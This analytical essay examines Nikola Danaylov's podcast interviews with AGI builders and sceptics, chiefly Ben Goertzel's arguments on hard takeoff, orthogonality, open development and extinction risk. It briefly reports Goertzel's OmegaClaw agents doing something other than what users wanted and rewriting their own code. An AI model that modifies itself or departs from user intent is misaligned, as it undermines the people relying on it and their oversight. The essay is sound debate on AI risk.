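On 29 October 2010, three days after Danaylov posted their interview, Goertzel published an essay about the Singularity Institute, which had helped to fund OpenCog. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, was responding to readers who had told him that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody. His name for their view was the "Scary Idea": anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from things he had heard and read:

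- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself too fast for people to stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- A hard takeoff from a design without a safety proof will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

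Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until a system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that level to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes after a takeoff.

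He was right that showing a disaster is possible doesn't show that it is likely. But he was proposing to build AGI, and not knowing the odds of extinction is a poor reason to go ahead. He needed a positive reason, and his was that people die every day of diseases AGI could help cure, and that unaided human minds might not be able to cope with the dangers of other new technologies.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real computer relies on our present understanding of physics, which may change, and nobody knows how to define "friendliness" as a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any efficient intelligent system would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow a proof, but it would need far too much computing power to run. I find these objections convincing and think a proof may never come, but that doesn't make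 an unproven design safe.

His alternative was to build early, limited AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. Once there was a solid theory, humanity could decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

### Goertzel's case and Shapira's reply

Taken together with his later interviews, Goertzel's argument goes like this:

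1. A powerful mind isn't hostile by default. The saying that power corrupts is about human psychology, and an engineered mind needn't share it.
2. People can give an AGI good values. They would make compassion one of its top-level goals and then raise it by working with it on useful things.
3. An AGI that starts out compassionate will probably stay that way as it improves itself.
4. Open development without a central owner stops a company or government from turning AGI to its own narrow ends.
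5. A world without AGI is also dangerous, because people already have weapons that might wipe them out.

He concludes that people should build AGI soon and in the open, and learn how to make it safe from the early versions.

In the 2026 debate, Shapira and Goertzel agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone but disagreed about whether it would. Goertzel added that buggy software connected to a country's weapons might kill everyone even without a superintelligence.

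Much of the discussion of safety concerned the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goals. Goertzel called it "dishonest and misleading", but he agreed with the weak version, that some possible mind is probably both brilliant and horrible in its values. He said this doesn't matter because nobody is going to pick a mind at random. He compared it to parenthood, saying that a random child might not love him, but he raised his own children in a specific way.

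Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. I think this is the weakest part of Goertzel's case. Parents work with a brain that evolution has already equipped for affection, shame and wanting approval. Goertzel accepts that children are born with the capability for compassion, and says that engineers would have to design the equivalent for an AGI. But then parenting an AGI can't be what makes the rest of the job easy. He still thinks the whole job is no harder than other major feats of engineering, if someone funds it.

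The two also didn't address each other's arguments about conflict. Shapira expects AI systems to get rapidly better at achieving goals, and since everyone lives "on the same game board", one agent's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that isn't what his life is about. The comparison works only because he loves his daughter. People who build a dam drown the animals in the valley without hating them, so an AGI would need to care about people, not just lack hostility toward them.

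Goertzel told Shapira that he had tried to show mathematically that a superintelligence with nasty values would probably become compassionate, but hadn't managed to convince himself. He found an argument that a compassionate one would tend to stay compassionate, but it works only for a system with enough computing power to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He has no such guarantee for a machine barely at human level.

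In a livestream three days later, Shapira accepted that goals tend to become stable eventually. But he thinks nobody has the tools to steer an early AGI towards good goals before that happens, so it will probably settle on bad ones. He didn't show that bad goals are probable, since we can't infer from a lack of guarantees which way a system will go. Goertzel still has to get through this period, though, and he himself calls the time between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous. On his own timeline it may last less than a year, which leaves very little time for the patient experiments he proposed in 2010.

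Some of those experiments have begun. Goertzel said that his OmegaClaw agents sometimes misunderstand what a user wants and do something else. Occasionally one rewrites its own code and stops working, so his team made each agent test changes on a copy of itself first. This is a sensible fix of the kind he had hoped to find by experiment, but these systems are weak and their failures are easy to notice. When Shapira asked when he would start giving up some capability for better alignment, Goertzel said that his projects hadn't reached that point yet.

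### Openness and speed

Goertzel favors open development mainly because he distrusts whoever would otherwise be in charge. He doesn't want Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each to control an early AGI. He told SuperDataScience that companies also tend to drift from their original aims. He said OpenAI began as an open non-profit and ended up closed and allied with a giant corporation, without anyone involved being a villain. He would rather see AGI developed like the internet and Linux, which no single party can take over or shut down.

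This is hard to reconcile with his biggest worry in the 2010 essay, that nasty people would get hold of early AGIs and use them for massive destruction, because publishing the code makes that easier. Shapira asked what would keep the peace among many owners of superhuman AI. For the period after superintelligence, Goertzel's answer is a "mindplex", a network of AIs that share their thoughts so freely that the network is something between a society and a single mind. He believes it would cooperate because cooperation solves more problems than conflict does. He conceded that a mindplex could be malevolent, and the idea does little to reduce the danger in the years before one exists.

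Open development also matters only if an open project reaches AGI first. In 2023 Goertzel admitted that SingularityNET, the decentralised AI platform he started in 2017, had attracted fewer users than he had hoped, partly because its blockchain was slow and expensive. He concluded that he would more or less have to launch something "way smarter than ChatGPT" on the platform.

His answer on speed depends on the same hope. Shapira asked if he would turn a dial that made every AI team work twice as fast. Goertzel said yes, because he thought he would get to AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway. The strongest systems of 2026 suggest that he is wrong about that, in which case the dial would bring forward the corporate and military race he fears.

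He wouldn't give a serious probability of doom and offered "π percent" as a joke. In 2023 he had said that nobody can rationally show that the risk is zero or very high, and that being an optimist or a pessimist about it mostly reflects a person's temperament.

### Voss, Rosa, Tarifi and de Garis

Voss told Danaylov that more intelligence would be good for mankind. Their second conversation, about rational ethics and whether higher intelligence can make people moral, suggests why he thought so. If people can work out right and wrong by reasoning, a better reasoner should be better at it. But a machine could work out what is right without caring about it, just as an intelligent fraudster knows that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway. Voss's optimism therefore depends on the orthogonality thesis being false in practice, unlike Goertzel's, which depends on someone building in the compassion.

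Marek Rosa was more concerned about the builders, because teams racing to AGI have a reason to skimp on safety if the careful team may lose. His company GoodAI devoted the second round of its General AI Challenge to this problem in 2018. Goertzel has the same fear about governments, but his remedy is to build AGI first, which would speed up the race if every team did the same.

Jad Tarifi plans to have AGI maximise collective freedom. One advantage of this goal is that nobody has to write down everything people value, because an AI that gives people more choices lets them decide what to value. But one person's freedom often limits another's, so somebody has to decide how to add them up. A system that maximised the total might also take a lot of freedom from a few people to give a little to many. And choosing a good goal doesn't make a system adopt it, a problem Shapira kept raising with Goertzel.

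Hugo de Garis spent his career trying to build artificial brains, and he expected the effort to end in a war that could kill billions. The war would be between people who want to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects" (short for artificial intellects), and people who would rather kill them than let it happen. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress. De Garis in effect agreed, but thought that some people would try to halt it by force. The two friends were still arguing about this on Future Day 2026. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026) describes the event, which was about whether the war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. De Garis has said that he feels torn, but he has generally favored building the machines.

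## How Danaylov challenged the optimists

Danaylov has challenged the optimists by questioning them on the show, inviting guests who disagree with them, and giving his own views in writing and speech. There is little written evidence of the questioning, but the episode list shows whom he invited, and his essays are online in full.

### Gadfly and midwife

Danaylov explained his method in October 2010, when he introduced the science journalist John Horgan on Singularity.FM. He said that he, as "Socrates," asked the questions, his guests answered, and the listeners made up their own minds. He added that he had opinions too, but didn't think anyone should value them much.

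Soldiers who served with Danaylov in Bulgaria nicknamed him Socrates as an insult because he asked too many questions, he told the interviewer Cadell Last in Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story* (summer 2026). He has since borrowed two images from Plato's Socrates. In a 2016 fundraising text on the website of IEET, a think tank with transhumanist roots, he wrote of "being a gadfly", the insect that stings a sluggish horse awake. He told Last that he was a midwife to other people's best ideas and that his goal was "not to tell you what to think".

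In Plato's *Theaetetus*, though, Socrates the midwife also checks whether the idea is sound, and he calls this the most important part of his art. Danaylov left out this check when he described the role to Last. In his version, Socrates only creates the atmosphere in which people give birth to their ideas. A guest with a bad idea about AGI could come across well on a show run that way.

Danaylov told Last that he used to make two or three hundred mistakes per interview in his questioning alone, and that he hopes he is now down to 50 or 60. He was still learning when he interviewed Goertzel.

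### What he raised with the builders

When interviewing Goertzel, Danaylov brought up the chances of surviving the singularity, an awkward subject for someone trying to build AGI. The notes Danaylov posted under the name Socrates don't show that the two men disagreed.

In his first set of notes on Peter Voss, Danaylov mentions "a dream that others have failed to accomplish for the past 50 years", but he lists the subject as Voss's excitement in pursuing it. Those failures could have been a strong objection, since Voss would need some reason to think he could succeed. A month later Danaylov asked him a question that mattered more for safety, "if and how higher intelligence can make us moral", which is first on the list of topics for that conversation. Voss's optimism largely depends on the answer, but the notes don't include it.

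*My video discussion with Socrates on Singularity Weblog* lists the subjects Marek Rosa discussed with Danaylov, including the obstacles to AGI and "teleology and the direction of the Universe" (Rosa, 2017). Rosa doesn't record who brought up teleology, the idea that things develop towards a fixed end. Danaylov may well have, since it later became his main complaint about Ray Kurzweil.

Joscha Bach was hard to interrupt, and Danaylov admits in *Joscha Bach* (Danaylov, 2018) that he had to do his best just to keep up. According to *Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI* (Socrates, 2024), Danaylov and Tarifi discussed the challenges of alignment and the need for collective human wisdom.

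The notes show that Danaylov raised risks and obstacles with most of the builders, but they include no exchange in which he presses one of them and gets a concession. The seven recordings with Goertzel, Voss, Bach and Tarifi (one with Goertzel and two with each of the others) total about ten and a half hours and may contain much sharper questions.

### The sceptics he invited

Horgan's episode came out on 9 October 2010, seventeen days before Goertzel's, so regular listeners heard the case against the singularity first. Danaylov had just interviewed Jason Silva, who believed that humanity would conquer death, and wanted the opposite view from Horgan, whom he called perhaps the best-known critic of Kurzweil and the singularity. Horgan had written *The End of Science*, about the limits of knowledge, and had claimed in the subtitle of a second book that the brain defies "replication".

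Danaylov interviewed Noam Chomsky in October 2013. The interview started late and lasted thirty minutes, and Danaylov was nervous and muddled some of his questions. But in *Noam Chomsky on AI* (Danaylov, 2013) he quotes an argument that any AGI builder ought to answer. Chomsky said that a program is a theory written in a notation that a machine can execute, so people should judge it, like any other theory, by whether it gives insight and understanding. He thought existing programs gave none, and regarded IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and its quiz-show computer Watson as little more than PR. He said a smart machine would require "a theory of being smart", and he thought we were "eons away" from one.

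Chomsky's argument is weak where it assumes that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Engineers train neural networks on data without first writing down how thinking works, and they only partly understand the results. Such systems helped produce the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that VentureBeat reported in November 2026, thirteen years after the interview. Chomsky could reply that we learn little from the proof about the human mind, which is what interests him as a linguist, but he would then no longer be making a forecast. His argument is a bigger problem for Goertzel than for OpenAI, because Goertzel set out to design a mind from a theory.

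Elsewhere, in Truthdig's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover (Video)*, Chomsky complains that for sixty years people have been promising him great things from computers in six months. That is a good reason to discount a builder's dates, and Goertzel's forecasts for 2016 and 2021 fit the pattern, but it doesn't prove that the next forecast will fail.

The physicist Richard Jones came on the show in 2016 to discuss his e-book *Against Transhumanism*. In *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism* (Danaylov, 2016), Danaylov says he books people he disagrees with because he thinks confronting a good argument is more honest than ignoring it, and because he often learns something. He rejected Jones's overall verdict but was surprised by how many specific points they agreed on. They also discussed whether molecules are the basic units of processing in the brain. If they are, a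 copy of the brain's wiring would miss much of what the brain does. That would be a serious problem for uploading a mind to a computer, but much less of one for AGI, which doesn't have to copy a brain.

In July 2025, Danaylov interviewed the science journalist Adam Becker, who argues that godlike AI and space empires are billionaires' fantasies, not scientific forecasts. Becker says that by presenting them as inevitable, the billionaires gain influence and draw attention away from war, climate change and inequality. In the episode notes on Play Podcasts, Danaylov calls Becker's book "sharp, timely, and necessary". Becker also appeared on StarTalk's *AGI Immortality Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, which covered whether intelligence is a single number that must grow exponentially, and why Moore's law, the long trend towards denser computer chips, has run into physical and economic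 limits. Those limits matter most for Kurzweil, who based his predicted dates on growth in computing power.

AI in 2026 is excellent at mathematics and much less reliable at office work, which supports the doubt about a single number. The charge of fantasy has held up less well. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), leading builders now think the singularity is starting, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described people as "standing in the foothills" of it. Becker would expect them to say so, and their word alone shouldn't persuade anyone, but the mathematical results are harder to dismiss. Becker could still be right that too few people control the technology, which is more worrying if the technology works.

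Danaylov interviewed the builders and these sceptics separately, so no builder had to answer one of the sceptics on air. His method requires listeners to compare the opposing arguments themselves.

### From manifesto to doubt

Danaylov was an optimist early on, though he hesitated briefly at first. Around 2009 he wrote *Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma*, in which he asked whether technology would replace biology and left readers to decide. Within months he had made up his own mind and written *A Transhumanist Manifesto* (Danaylov, 2010). The version he posted six weeks after the Goertzel interview borrows Marx's rhetoric to tell transhumanists that they have "nothing to lose but their biology".

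Even then he set conditions, writing that "not all change is progress" and that intelligence must show empathy and minimise suffering. But he also called compassion "the ultimate measure of intelligence", which makes a superintelligence kind by definition. Defining intelligence this way would not make a machine that is superb at chemistry and indifferent to people any less dangerous. On this point he was more optimistic than Goertzel, who thinks people have to build compassion into the machine.

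In the clearest exchange Danaylov has described from the show, the guest challenged him. In the podcast's early years, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder advised him to treat the singularity as one camera lens among several, each of which distorts the world differently. Danaylov told Last that this blew his mind, because he had been "a total singularity fan" for four or five years and had seen everything through that one idea.

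His confidence faded gradually. In an interview that he reposted as *Socrates on the Wow Signal Podcast* (Socrates, 2013), he bet on a slow take-off rather than a hard one. By 2015 he had interviewed 170 experts and, according to the synopsis in *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (Danaylov, 2015), was less convinced than before that the singularity would happen at all. He had therefore had doubts for at least nine years when he published *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas* (Danaylov, 2024). There he called manifestos often naive and "dangerously" utopian, and announced that he was "back to Hamlet". He worried about people who act with great certainty and little reflection. He didn't discuss AGI, so the essay gives no reason to revise AGI timelines.

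In 2026, fourteen years after interviewing Kurzweil, Danaylov made his harshest criticism of him on Last's programme. Kurzweil divides the history of the cosmos into six epochs, the last of which ends with the universe waking up. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (Danaylov, 2026), Danaylov calls this creationism in scientific clothing, because it promises immortality and abundance and treats humanity as a chosen species. The resemblance is real, but Kurzweil could be right about human-level AI in 2029 even if he is wrong about the universe waking up.

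Danaylov also rejects Silicon Valley's claim that nobody can stop or steer technology. He cites his childhood in communist Bulgaria, when East and West had roughly the same trains and spaceships but used them to build very different societies. This is a good argument that technology doesn't determine politics. But it also suggests that rival systems tend to build the same machines, which is close to the view he rejects.

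This criticism does not fit Goertzel well. He is hardly a determinist, since his forecasts depend on whether people really try, and Danaylov titled Goertzel's episode "The Future Is Ours To Create". The transhumanist Giulio Prisco made a similar defence in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism* (Prisco, 2015), calling Jones's charge of determinism a "strawman". But Goertzel wrote in 2010 that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress, and Danaylov disagrees with him on that point.

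### "Intelligence scales. Wisdom does not."

Danaylov's motto is that technology is "the How, not the Why or What". He told Last that he had pushed this distinction from the beginning, and that it made him unpopular at conferences in 2011 and 2012, where he told engineers that nobody else cared about their technical details. The conditions in his manifesto partly bear him out. He gave the idea its latest form in March 2026, in *We Don't Need More. We Need Better* (Danaylov, 2026), a short essay made up mostly of aphorisms. With what he told Last, it amounts to this argument:

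1. Technology amplifies what people intend, but it doesn't supply the intention.
2. Data can tell people what is the case, but not what ought to be.
3. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about justice, so more intelligence won't settle what AI should be for.
4. The more powerful the AI, the more damage a bad choice of ends will do.
5. People should therefore work out the ends, through ethics and politics, before they build the technology.

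Intelligence can help with ends more than he allows. Many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, such as whether a fish feels pain, and a capable AI could settle some or show people where their principles conflict. But some disagreements would remain, and those are enough to support the fourth and fifth steps.

The first step is more doubtful, because an AI can also do things that nobody intended. Goertzel's own agents sometimes misunderstand a request and do something else. If an AGI did this on a large scale, it could cause a disaster even if its makers had excellent aims. Danaylov seems to have noticed this gap in the argument. Later in 2026 he wrote an essay called "Why a Good Why Is Also Not Enough". Singularity Weblog summarises it as a warning about Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, so a system can work as designed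 and still do harm.

The argument doesn't show that AGI is far off, or that engineers can't align it with whatever ends people choose. If Goertzel's dates are right, the argument becomes more urgent, because people have only a few years to choose those ends.

Goertzel's "why" is a compassionate AGI, owned by nobody, that cures diseases and protects people from other dangerous technologies. This answers a good part of Danaylov's question. But compassionate people can disagree about assisted dying, and an AGI that runs hospitals would have to follow one policy or the other, even if having no owner doesn't determine which.

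Tarifi comes closer to what Danaylov asks for. Danaylov told Last that he judges technology by whether it produces "greater freedom or lesser freedom". Tarifi wants his AGI to simulate possible futures and choose actions that increase people's ability to know, choose, act and renew themselves. Rosa stated a similar aim in 2017, to maximise humanity's future options. All three men have much the same "why", but they still need a measure of freedom that an AGI couldn't satisfy while making people worse off.

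### The claim he found credible

In December 2025 Danaylov wrote that he had heard "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived". He kept saying "Wow" during the interview. He hedged by making the title a question, adding that this might only be the foundation of AGI, and leaving readers to decide whether it was the moment or just a new chapter in the race. But Danaylov himself, not Tarifi, called the announcement "serious, technically grounded".

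He had little to base it on. His notes describe the design and the vision but mention no test result or outside check, and Integral AI's announcement had no scores either. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, a post on the site of the AI vendor Stork, describes a launch by press release, web page and tweet, with no live demonstration at a major conference. Danaylov did not meet the standard he had set for his audience in an early talk about podcasting and the future, posted on Singularity Weblog: "Be skeptical, ask questions, measure and dig deeper!"

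Danaylov's enthusiasm is consistent with his argument about ends, since someone can believe that AGI has arrived and still ask what it is for. But it suggests that the argument is little help in judging a technical claim. He had spent years telling engineers that the "how" mattered less, and this claim had to be judged entirely on the "how". Danaylov may also have found Tarifi easier to believe because he already agreed with Tarifi's talk of freedom.

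Danaylov could have found objections in his own work. Tarifi also wants a "Supernet", a worldwide network of AGI agents that would coordinate factories, laboratories and homes, all guided by one measure of freedom. Danaylov told Last that relying on a single path is dangerous because evolution survives by trying many things at once, and his warning about Goodhart's law applies to a system with one target. None of this appears in the notes on Tarifi. In July 2026 he removed "Breaking" from the title but left "credible claim" in the text.
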